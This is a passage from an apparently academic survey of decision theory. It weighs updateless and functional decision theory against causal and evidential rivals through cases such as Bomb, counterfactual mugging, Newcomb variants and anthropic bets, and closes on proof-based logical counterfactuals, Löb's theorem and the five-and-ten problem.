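The variant still pays in retro blackmail, because no policy it adopts causally affects the copy of its code that the researcher already holds. It would turn down a free rewrite that made it refuse to pay, for the same reason.

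The updateless causal agent approves of its own procedure, would resist improvement and loses money to anyone who holds its original code. It fails the condition on counterfactuals because it has the wrong account of what depends on its policy, and it uses the same account to judge any proposed correction. An FDT agent also approves of its own procedure, and judges by its own account that the causal agent's is worse. Reflective consistency rules out ordinary CDT but doesn't settle which of these two is better. The case against the updateless causal agent has to rest on something else, such as how much money each agent ends up with.

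### Two priors that never meet

The same thing happens with priors. Suppose two updateless agents, Ana and Ben, are travelling to a lake that neither has seen. Ana's prior gives a 99% chance that the water is salty, and Ben's gives 20%. They arrive, taste the water, and find that it is fresh.

The two agents now agree on ordinary decisions. If someone offers them an even-odds bet that the water is fresh, both take it, because what they do after tasting fresh water doesn't affect what happens if the lake is salty.

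Then Omega appears and asks each of them for $100. Had the water been salt, it explains, it would have given $200 to anyone who it predicted would pay in the present case. By their priors, a policy of paying is worth:

- to Ana: 0.99 × $200 − 0.01 × $100 = $197
- to Ben: 0.20 × $200 − 0.80 × $100 = −$40

Ana pays and Ben refuses. Two updating agents with Ana's and Ben's priors would both refuse, because both would now be sure that the water is fresh. Ana and Ben have seen the same things and agree about every fact they have observed, but no further evidence will make them agree on whether to pay, because neither lets evidence change the probabilities they use to rank policies. If Omega comes back every day with the same offer about the same lake, Ana pays $100 every day. If she finds out that her makers copied the 99% from a misprinted map, she still uses it. Each thinks the other's procedure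 is worse and would refuse to swap.

An updateless agent can still learn. Ana acts on the taste of the water whenever her payoff after each observation depends only on what she does after that observation, which is true of most situations. A poor prior harms her only when someone rewards or punishes her in one situation for what she would do in another, but that harm is permanent.

Reflective consistency does not determine which prior an updateless agent should have, because whatever prior an agent has, the policy that is best by that prior will look best to it. The agent could use whatever it believed when it became updateless, but then two copies of a program that made the switch a week apart could disagree permanently because of what one of them read in between. It could instead go further back, to a prior that gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions, but those weights depend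 on the language used to write the descriptions. Evolution might favour agents whose priors suit the worlds they live in, which would explain why successful agents have decent priors but not which prior an agent should have.

Some discussions of UDT avoid the question by treating the weights as degrees of caring about different possible worlds. On this reading, Ana cares more about salt-lake worlds than Ben does, and neither has made a mistake. But then we can't call Ana's prior a bad one, even if it came from a misprint. Dai, discussing a related theory, has said that he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.

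### Values that refer to oneself

The condition on utilities also raises a less obvious difficulty, because Dai's theory assigns utility to complete histories of the world. A history can record that one copy of a person is happy and another is not, but it cannot record that I am the happy one. Most people seem to have some indexical values, which are values that depend on who, where or when the person holding them is.

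A case from Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* shows why they cause trouble. Somebody is about to copy an egoist. Afterwards one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist has an even chance of being either one, so the options are worth:

- the chooser takes one unit: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- the chooser gives two units: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

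The egoist wants the chooser to be generous, but a chooser who is still an egoist takes the one unit. So the egoist would want to become a different kind of agent before the copying starts. The conflict arises because "me" now refers to a different person, and it doesn't require a predictor or any surprising information. Impatient people have a similar conflict between their earlier and later selves, because "now" comes to refer to a different time.

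Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. Its utility could depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the rewards it perceives. It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent itself. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Only the second design is reflectively consistent. Agents built in the other two ways refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although they would have committed in advance to paying. Humans are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so the second design doesn't fit them unless they began as one of the others and have since changed.

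One reader objected that selfishness doesn't require a description of oneself, because a value can refer to whoever holds it, much as a memory address refers to whatever is stored there on a particular computer. This seems right as an account of how people manage to be selfish, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because after the copying two people hold the same value and it refers to a different person in each case.

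A selfish agent that notices the problem must change to become reflectively consistent, but this requirement doesn't determine which change it should make. It has at least two options. It can freeze its values by writing down a description of the person it now cares about and caring about that person from then on. An agent whose care narrows with each observation would choose this by its own standards. Alternatively, it can conclude that the narrowing was an error and return to its earlier values. If it returns to the values it had before its first observation, it is no longer selfish. Dai doesn't know which option is right, and he adds that a person might also keep an inconsistent procedure because they value deciding in a way that isn't too alien.

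### Bets between copies

Stuart Armstrong shows in his technical report on anthropic decision theory that how copies should act also depends on what they value. Anthropic problems are about what to think or do when the number of people in one's position depends on the fact one is unsure of. In the best known, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads, and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3 when she wakes.

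Armstrong's theory determines what she should do without using that probability. The agent uses the plain odds of the coin and chooses as though it controlled every decision linked to its own. These links are self-confirming, because if all the copies believe they will decide alike and act on that belief, they do decide alike. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory.

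In a version with copies, heads creates one person and tails creates two, in separate rooms. Each can buy, for x dollars, a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Whatever one of them decides, the other does too, so the value of a policy of buying depends on how they count each other's money:

| What each person values | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Buys if x is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone's total money** | −x | 2(1 − x) | 1 − 1.5x | 2/3 |
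| **Everyone's average money** | −x | 1 − x | 0.5 − x | 1/2 |

People who care about the total will bet as if tails had a probability of 2/3, while people who care about the average will bet as if it had a probability of 1/2, even though both groups have the same evidence and the same beliefs about the coin.

It is harder to work out what selfish people would pay, because the updateless calculation doesn't identify any copy as "me". One can model a selfish copy as halfway between a copy that adds the other's money to its own and a copy that subtracts it. On tails, buying is worth 2(1 − x) to the first and zero to the second, so the average is 1 − x, and the selfish copy also buys below 1/2. That seems sensible, but it depends on how selfishness is represented, and another representation could give a different price.

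The same arithmetic applies to the Presumptuous Philosopher puzzle. Two theories of the universe are equally likely on the evidence, but one implies N times as many observers. On one popular view of anthropic probability, a philosopher can then be almost certain of the larger universe without doing an experiment. In Armstrong's approach, people who care about the total will pay up to N/(N + 1) dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the universe is the larger one, because a win there would benefit more of them. People who care about the average will pay only up to 50 cents. Armstrong takes a similar approach to the Doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that humanity will probably end soon. He concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply.

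A defender of updateless choice can regard this as progress, since it replaces a persistent dispute about probability with a question about values. Dai, who made a similar move in his own theory, is less sure. It is an open question where the values should come from, and he points out that philosophers do not have a great record of solving ethical problems.

### Dai's later assessment

In September 2023, fourteen years after he proposed UDT, Dai wrote that he was really not sure whether it was on the right track. It had looked like a clear advance at first, because it seemed to handle Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, counterfactual mugging and anthropic reasoning. He now thought it had mainly shown that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised. His list of unsolved problems included indexical values, the source of anthropic preferences, the definition of logical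 counterfactuals, how updateless agents behave in games, and how humans, who cannot read their own source code, should reason about whose decisions match theirs.

One item on the list bears directly on whether agents would keep their procedures. In a large population, 90% of agents use UDT and 10% use CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. They meet in random pairs for a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs. If the UDT agents cooperate with everyone, the averages are:

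- UDT agents: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- CDT agents: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

Cooperating is the UDT agents' best policy, because if they all defected, everyone would get 1. A UDT agent with a chance to switch secretly to CDT would decline, because it expects the other UDT agents to reason as it does and switch too. A CDT agent averages 2.8, more than a UDT agent, and would also decline to switch, because joining the cooperators would cut its average to about 1.8. Dai worries that this weakens a main argument for UDT, which is that agents who start with another decision theory would want to move towards it.

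A common reply is that any small group that defects against a large group of cooperators will profit, whatever theory its members hold. Dai answers that the situation is not symmetrical, because a few UDT agents among many CDT agents gain no advantage when the CDT agents defect against everyone. Others reply that the UDT agents are still doing as well for themselves as they can, and never aimed to beat the minority. Whether the game is fair in the required sense is also debatable, because what the other players do is tied to the choice of only one kind of player, as in the game against a copy of an FDT agent. But a defender of UDT who excludes the game for this reason needs to explain why a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma should still count as a fair opponent.

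## Whether it is rational to carry out a policy at a known loss

The cooperators in Dai's mixed population follow the best policy open to them and still earn less than the defectors they meet. An agent on its own can lose much more by following its policy. It may know exactly how much it will lose, and that nobody will ever find out what it did. Updateless theorists think it should act on the policy anyway. MacAskill and Schwarz think this advice shows that something is wrong with the theory.

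### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known test case, Bomb. The last person left in the universe faces two open boxes and must take one. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and whoever takes Left will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated this person and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The person has a happy life to look forward to and will never face another prediction.

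CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left. It reasons that if its decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, the box would be empty, and it would save $100.

The policy calculation gives the same answer if the simulation also saw a bomb. Let D be the amount of money whose loss the agent would consider as bad as burning to death. Before the prediction, the expected losses are:

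- take Left on seeing a bomb: D × 10⁻²⁴
- take Right on seeing a bomb: almost exactly $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶. People who drive across town to save a few dollars accept a risk of death far greater than one in 10²⁴.

A commenter on MacAskill's post noticed that he never specified what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, the prediction depends on what the agent would do on seeing no bomb. An updateless agent would take the empty box for free, so it can see a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. Its choice on seeing a bomb doesn't affect the prediction, so its best policy in that case is the commonsense one of taking Right. The case is therefore a problem for updateless theories only if the simulated agent sees a bomb.

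MacAskill argues that in that version FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any plausible theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. He replies to the possible objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that one can be certain of one's evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

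Demski defends taking Left by appealing to the policy's expected result. If a trillion trillion agents with this policy met the predictor, about one would burn and the rest would pay nothing. If they had the opposite policy, nearly all of them would pay $100. Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents predictably get into it. MacAskill's story implies that the predictor could have kept Left empty, so on Demski's view a fair assessment must count that outcome too.

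This explains how Demski would grade an agent, but it gives the agent facing the bomb no reason to care about the grade. Her situation is extremely improbable but possible, and a theory of choice should give her a reason to act as it recommends.

### Commitment and ignorance as arguments

Before the predictor ran her simulation, even a CDT agent would have committed to taking Left if D was below $10²⁶. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from cases like this that an agent should act as though it had made the commitment. Burgess used the toxin puzzle to reject that inference, and Bomb makes it easier to see why. The agent had reason to commit because the commitment would lead the simulation to take Left, but taking Left now can't cause that. The agent therefore needs some other reason to burn, and the dispute is over whether it has one.

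Yudkowsky and Soares also object to theories whose followers would pay to stay ignorant, as an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold when the boxes are transparent. Ignorance can be worth paying for when someone can still react to it. A bank clerk who doesn't know the combination of the safe, for example, is a poor target for a robber. But an EDT agent would buy the blindfold even after the predictor had filled the boxes and left, as long as it believed she had foreseen the purchase. By then no one can react to the agent's ignorance, so the argument counts against EDT but not against CDT, whose followers take both boxes whether or not they can see inside and so have no use for a blindfold.

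Yudkowsky and Soares, whom MacAskill quotes, think both arguments get their force from a third, that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. They would plausibly endorse binding oneself in advance or avoiding information if doing so were important for getting more utility. They ask the reader to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she adopts the "correct" theory and does worse.

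MacAskill answers that what a parent should hope for depends on what the parent knows. Suppose a long-dead predictor filled the daughter's boxes. A parent who hasn't looked inside would hope she follows EDT or FDT, because that would be a sign that the million is there, but a parent who has looked would hope she follows CDT and takes both boxes. The textbook argument thus judges the daughter's theory by whether it is good or bad news. EDT measures value this way, but a causal theorist need not.

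### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Schwarz makes the same objection with lower stakes. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer asks for a one-time payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in a similar position again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it.

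Schwarz accepts that it can be useful to be someone who refuses, but he complains that FDT treats the usefulness of this disposition as a reason to perform the act. The benefit of refusing arises in situations where no demand comes, so applying FDT means valuing an act by cases in which nobody performs it. Schwarz calls the recommendation insane but admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

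MacAskill uses chess to explain how the standard that makes an act right can differ from the procedure a person should use to choose. Checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as asking mostly which procedure would earn an agent the most over its life, and then judging each act by whether it conforms to that procedure. CDT and EDT judge acts directly, so on this reading FDT isn't their rival. FDT also wouldn't be the best procedure for a human being, because no brain could carry out its calculations, or those of CDT or EDT, at every moment.

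MacAskill would keep CDT and apply it to everything that has effects, including acts, characters and rules. Under this "global" CDT, defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a cooperator is the right sort of person to be if others can recognise cooperators or will meet them again. This can explain much of FDT's appeal. But global CDT gives an agent no reason to be a cooperator when its only opponent is a copy that already exists, because the agent's character can't affect the copy.

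Schwarz suggests getting the good results another way, by changing what agents want. If each player in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma values the other's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is worth 4 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, while defecting is worth 3 and 2 respectively. A CDT agent with these values therefore cooperates. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, so few would blackmail it.

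Schwarz thinks evolution may have produced people like this, so the success of cooperators in our world needn't count in favour of FDT. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like that practically never arise. His proposal is sensible for an engineer, but a selfish agent can't use it to get more of what it already wants.

Gauthier rejected the separation between useful dispositions and rational acts. Writing about nuclear deterrence in 1984, he argued that if it is rational to form a conditional intention, it is rational to carry it out when the condition arises, even if a threat has failed and carrying it out will only do harm. By 1994 he had weakened this view, holding that an agent should keep to a plan only while she expects to do better under it than if she had never adopted it.

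The hitchhiker passes this test, since being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than dying in the desert. The agent in Bomb fails it, because without the plan to take Left she would have lost only $100. The test therefore allows her to take Right, but it allows the predictor's simulation of her to do so for the same reason. If the simulation takes Right, the predictor puts the bomb in Left, and the plan never saves anyone $100.

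Meacham's cohesive decision theory contains no such release. If the agent's initial beliefs cover the predictor, and if D is below $10²⁶, the agent takes Left because it would have bound itself to do so at the start. Gauthier's later view avoids the most shocking advice but gives up some of the benefits of being predictable. Meacham's theory keeps those benefits, but an agent who follows it will occasionally take an action it knows will be disastrous.

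### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often put the argument from winnings as a taunt to people who take both boxes: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Causal theorists, James Joyce among them, reply that the two groups had different options:

| | What the agent usually faces | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxer** | A choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Two-boxer** | A choice between $0 and $1,000 | $1,000 |

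The two-boxer made the most of a poor choice, and the one-boxer threw away $1,000.

Defenders of two-boxing usually add that the predictor rewards irrationality, as someone might by paying people who choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this explains why a theory known to be bad does well in an isolated case. We already know that choosing alphabetically gives bad answers elsewhere, and they think the same of EDT because of the smoking cases. But they argue that the charge assumes what it is meant to prove when it is used by itself against a new theory. One-boxers face better options because of how they choose.

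MacAskill accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of begging the question in turn. A causal theorist also claims to maximise expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and the two sides disagree about how to calculate it. At various points, Yudkowsky and Soares refer to an agent's lifetime gains, averages over repeated dilemmas, results in "fair" problems, and what an agent would have received had it observed something else. These measures can rank the theories differently.

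Schwarz illustrates this with transparent boxes. Among agents who see a full box B, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more than those who follow FDT. Among agents who see an empty box, CDT agents do at least as well as FDT agents. But among all agents who enter the room, FDT agents do far better, because more of them find the million. In Bomb, agents who take Right do much better than those who take Left among agents who see a bomb, but about $100 worse among all agents the predictor examines. These figures don't establish which group is the right one to compare.

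### When the richer group has not chosen better

In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal argues that comparing rich one-boxers with poor two-boxers can be misleading. He first shows how someone could stage Newcomb's problem today. The predictor sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. She learns how often each category takes one box by first running trials on people she has tricked into believing her predictions are already accurate.

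Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor predicts the more common choice in each category, she is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If she instead predicts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, she is right about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT recommends taking one box whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%, provided that participants don't know too much about their own category. A participant who knew exactly how the predictor treats people like them would learn nothing further about the prediction from their own choice.

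Neal thinks one should take both boxes here, and he supports this with a simpler, impersonal version. The predictor now makes a single prediction for a whole population, and fills everybody's box B if most people in it would take one box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and at first consider the two equally likely. Somebody who sees herself as typical will treat her own choice as a sign of what the majority does, so for an EDT agent the options are worth:

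- one box: 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000
- both boxes: 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. But everyone in a population finds the same thing in box B, so those who take both boxes always leave $1,000 richer than their one-boxing neighbours. One-boxers would be richer on average only if we pooled people from one-boxing and two-boxing populations, and that would be because of the people around them.

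Neal also changes the smoking case so that the lesion affects which decision rule people use. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. People with the lesion tend to reason in a way that leads them to smoke, and they also tend to get cancer. If a non-smoker asks a dying smoker why he is dying if he is so smart, the smoker can answer that he has the lesion through no fault of his own. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because smokers and non-smokers have the same desires.

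Neal's examples are aimed at EDT, but they also limit what a defender of FDT can say. An FDT agent in the impersonal problem would take both boxes too, unless it thought that enough of the population shared its decision function to change the majority's choice. By taking both boxes, it would put itself in the group that is poorer in the pooled figures. Anyone who accepts FDT's advice here can't also hold that the richer group must have chosen better. The argument from winnings must also show that the difference is due to the agents' own choices, which requires the disputed account of what depends on a choice.

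### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and he supplies a definition. In his models, equations determine each variable from its causes and a random term, and an agent is one complete setting of the random terms. He adds a variable for the decision theory that each agent follows. A theory's performance is the average utility that would result if somebody, such as a government that controls education, made the whole population follow it.

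Let x be the small sum in Newcomb's problem and z the large one. The score of a theory d is

E(U(d)) = x × P(two boxes under d) + z × [1 − P(prediction of two boxes under d)]

Everybody takes both boxes under CDT and, if the predictor is accurate enough, one box under EDT. Write Δ for how much more often she would predict two boxes if the population followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT scores higher if

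Δ < x/z,

which for the usual sums means Δ below 0.001.

A predictor who relies on age, sex and education can be quite accurate about people as they are, but changing everyone's decision theory wouldn't change those facts, so Δ is zero and CDT comes out $1,000 ahead. If she instead reads eye movements or brain activity that reveal how people decide, Δ could be 0.98, and EDT would come out $979,000 ahead. Which theory does better depends on how much her predictions would change if people changed their decision theory, and we can't infer that from her past accuracy.

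Sjölander doesn't score FDT. In his model, if we also assume that the predictor treats theories alike when they recommend the same act, any theory that made everyone take one box would score the same as EDT. An FDT agent that knew how the predictor worked would presumably take both boxes if the predictor relied on age and education, and one box if the predictor modelled people's reasoning. It would then match the better of CDT and EDT in each case.

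A causal theorist can accept this way of scoring theories, because it measures what adopting a theory would cause, but she needn't accept that it settles which acts are rational. In Bomb, this score favours taking Left, since a population of people who took Left would lose almost nothing, while those who took Right would lose $100 each. MacAskill could agree with every figure and repeat that the score evaluates procedures rather than acts.

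### Four reasons to act as UDT says

Even somebody who wants to act on the best policy may have one of several reasons, and they don't all cover the same cases. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), Stastny asks what could move a person who wasn't born an updateless agent to behave like one. Applied to Bomb, with a simulation that also sees a bomb, the four motives give different answers:

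| Motive | Would the agent take Left? |
|---|---|
| **A general commitment made earlier** | Only if it made the commitment in time |
| **Concern for other possible worlds** | Yes, if it cares about them enough |
| **Suspicion of being the simulation** | Yes, if it already expects to take Left |
| **Rejection of theories that update** | Yes |

An agent that expects to meet many predictors can commit now to doing whatever it would have wanted to commit to, had it known about each problem. A causal agent's commitment doesn't cover predictions made before it, just as when a CDT agent rewrites itself, but an evidential agent's commitment can. The predictor in Bomb died long ago, so a causal agent that committed recently takes Right. Committing gives neither agent a reason to follow the policy in a problem it was already in before it could commit.

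An agent may instead care about what happens in worlds where it saw something else. In counterfactual mugging, it would pay for the sake of the world in which the coin landed heads. This can justify paying even if the agent made no commitment, but not if it is an orthodox CDT agent, because its payment has no causal effect on that world. It also requires unusual preferences, since to take Left in Bomb, a person must accept being burned so that possible versions of herself who see no bomb can keep $100.

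Neal argues that even CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the agent might be the predictor's simulation. He reasons that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating people's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of the mind, the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell whether she was the simulation or the original.

In Bomb, the same reasoning supports whichever choice the agent expects to make. Suppose it cares only about what happens to the original and thinks it is equally likely to be anyone in its position who sees a bomb. If it expects to take Left, the simulation sees a bomb every time and the original only once in 10²⁴ cases. It is then almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left saves the original from paying $100. If it expects to take Right, both see a bomb, so it has an even chance of being the original, and taking Left would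 be far too dangerous.

Stastny calls this route hairy. Simulating a very capable agent takes a lot of computation, and a rough simulation may behave differently from the original. A predictor could also simulate a version of the agent with other goals, and that version would have no reason to help. Some combinations of a decision theory with a theory of which observer one is also lead an agent to accept bets it is certain to lose. Stastny thinks distrust of such reasoning is the best motive for giving up theories that update and adopting UDT directly. Anyone who does so still has to choose a prior and a precise version of UDT.

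The first motive also allows a more modest reading of updateless choice, as a way of staying loyal to one's earlier self. This reading needs no new theory of rational choice. A person resolves once to act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, and later keeps the resolution, much as she gets up at the hour she set the night before. She can admit that taking Left is a terrible act by her present standards. She needn't claim that her choice changes the past, or that anyone who takes Right is irrational.

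Explaining the behaviour by an earlier commitment makes it easier to understand and fits most of what people say about promises and plans. But the explanation still requires an account of what would have followed from each commitment, and it provides no guidance for people who never made one. It must also explain why the person keeps her resolution once she sees the bomb. If she is unable to break it, she is no longer choosing, because a mechanism she installed earlier determines what she does. If she could break it but cares more about loyalty to her past self than about her life, she has changed her utilities, as Schwarz recommended, and her action can be rational according to CDT.

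### Disagreements about facts and about the word "rational"

Evidence or a clearer description of the case could settle some of these disputes. A fuller description of Bomb could specify what the simulation saw. An experiment could in principle test the causal question of whether predictions would change if people changed their decision theory. Psychologists could study whether people can bind themselves to a policy by resolving to follow it. It also matters to an engineer deciding what to build how often anyone meets a predictor who models their reasoning, and Schwarz's preference for caring CDT agents depends on this hardly ever happening.

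Other disputes are about what a theory recommends. MacAskill suggests that an FDT agent whose prior was that it preferred avocado sandwiches would still choose avocado after tasting both and finding that it preferred hummus. Demski answers that a policy specifies a separate choice for each of these two possible findings, and that eating hummus is the best choice, judged by the prior, if the agent finds that it prefers hummus. He is right about updateless theories as their proponents define them, so this example gives no reason to reject them.

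Once the details of Bomb are settled, MacAskill and Demski can agree on every number in it. MacAskill can grant that an agent designed to take Left has better prospects before the prediction, and Demski can grant that taking Right causes less harm once the bomb is in the box. Taking Left is rational if "rational" describes the procedure with the best prospects, while taking Right is rational if it describes the act with the best consequences from here on. To that extent, they disagree only about what "rational" means, and using a separate word for each meaning would end the disagreement.

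A definition won't help a person in front of the bomb decide which box to take. Stastny observes that acting updatelessly means, roughly, doing something that is bad by one's current beliefs and values. Unless the person choosing cares about other possible worlds or suspects that she is a simulation, no argument from what she now believes and wants will lead her to take Left. She would have to give her earlier standpoint authority over her present one, and philosophers disagree about whether anything could require her to do that.

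## Defining logical counterfactuals by proof search

MacAskill and Demski disagree about Bomb, but both accept that the left-hand box would have been empty if the agent's procedure had returned "Left". For an agent that takes Right, this is a claim about a fixed program returning something it does not return. Logical decision theories need a claim like this for every option the agent rejects. One way to supply these claims is to ask what one can prove instead of what would happen.

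### A false "if"

Suppose a deterministic program chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, wants only money, and will in fact take the $10. To see that this is the better choice, it has to compare the $10 with what it would get by taking the $5. But anyone with its source code and enough time can prove that it will not take the $5, so the comparison supposes something logically impossible, like a different answer to 6288 + 1048. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call conditionals with impossible premises like this one "counterpossibles".

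Conditional probability cannot handle logical counterfactuals whose condition has probability 0, because it is undefined there. An EDT agent certain of taking both boxes cannot evaluate taking one for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent cannot avoid the problem, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including what its own code returns. A little uncertainty makes the conditional probability defined but not necessarily sensible. In one of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it is malfunctioning, so it expects a terrible result from the right path however good that path is.

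The "if" of ordinary logic, material implication, has the opposite fault. "If P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. For a program that doesn't take the $5, "if it takes the $5, it gets $5" and "if it takes the $5, it gets a million dollars" are both true.

But the agent can't prove every true statement. It can prove that taking the $5 yields $5 from the rules of the game alone. To prove that taking the $5 yields a million dollars, it would first have to prove that it won't take the $5. So an agent that acts only on implications it can prove might find only the sensible ones.

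### An algorithm that searches for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT built on this idea. It uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since one can encode programs and proofs as numbers, PA can express statements about what a program returns.

The world is a program E that computes an outcome. It contains the agent's program A, which returns a policy, and it may run A more than once, for instance when a predictor examines the agent. The algorithm receives the source code of both programs, a list of outcomes from best to worst, and a list of policies. It then works as follows:

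1. Start with the best outcome, o.
2. For each policy π in order, check whether PA proves "if A returns π, then E returns o".
3. Return the first policy for which PA proves this.
4. If there is no such policy, move to the next outcome and go through the policies again.
5. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

An agent that uses the algorithm to make its own decisions supplies its own code as A.

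In retro blackmail, the researcher predicts the agent from a copy of its original code. Soares and Fallenstein leave out the agent's chance to rewrite itself, because the algorithm doesn't need it. The possible outcomes are 0, −100 and −150, in millions of dollars, and the policies are Pay and Refuse. The search begins with the best outcome:

- **Outcome 0, policy Pay.** If A returns Pay, the researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and E returns −100. The algorithm finds no proof that E returns 0.
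- **Outcome 0, policy Refuse.** If A returns Refuse, the researcher foresees this and does not release the virus, so E returns 0. PA proves this, and the algorithm returns Refuse.

A CDT agent needed a separate probability q for what the program in the researcher's hands would do. Here the agent and that program are both A, so assuming an output for one means assuming it for the other, and no one has to draw a graph linking them. If the researcher's copy were in another programming language, a proof would first have to show that it returns whatever A returns. The search will find this proof if one exists in PA.

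The step about Pay has a gap. PA proves that paying leads to −100. If PA also proved that paying leads to 0, it would prove that A does not return Pay, and the argument so far does not rule out such a proof.

The algorithm also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. A search for a proof ends if there is one but may otherwise run forever, so the algorithm consults the oracle to learn that PA does not prove a sentence. Nobody can build a halting oracle, but Soares and Fallenstein consider this acceptable because they want to define the best policy, not to write a program that anyone would run.

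A more serious problem is that the algorithm gives no useful answer in many ordinary problems. If a predictor is right only 99% of the time, taking one box does not imply any particular payoff, so the algorithm has nothing to prove and falls back on the first policy on its list. The same happens if the payoffs are certain but PA is too weak to prove them, which is likely when other agents are searching for proofs about this one.

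### Löb's theorem

The gap in the argument about Pay matters because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". One might expect PA to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since this only says that if P has a proof, it is true. Löb showed that PA proves it only for sentences that it already proves:

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P.

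If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P is equivalent to the statement that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself. S is equivalent to "if PA proves S, then P". Assume that PA proves □P → P, and reason as follows:

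1. Suppose PA proves S. Then it proves "if PA proves S, then P".
2. PA can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves S. Putting the two together, it proves P.
3. By the assumption □P → P, it follows that P is true.
4. So if PA proves S, then P. This is what S says, and since PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, it proves S.
5. By step 2, PA therefore proves P.

The theorem causes trouble for an agent that decides by proof, because the agent's finding a proof can make the proved statement true.

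### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show the trouble with a program choosing between the two bills. The universe U pays whatever the agent A takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

"if A takes the $5, U pays x, and if A takes the $10, U pays y",

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. This looks safe, because the right figures are x = 5 and y = 10.

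Now let P be the sentence "if A takes the $5, U pays 5, and if A takes the $10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. If A searches for long enough, it finds a proof in which x is greater than y.
3. A therefore takes the $5.
4. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. A does not take the $10, so the second half of P has a false "if", which makes it true as well.
6. P is therefore true. Steps 1 to 5 have established □P → P.
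7. They rely only on the source code of A and U, so PA can prove □P → P too.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. A finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing, and that claim is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof "spurious", although every step is valid. Giving the agent more time does not help, since it needs a long search to find the proof. A little doubt about the situation does not help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does.

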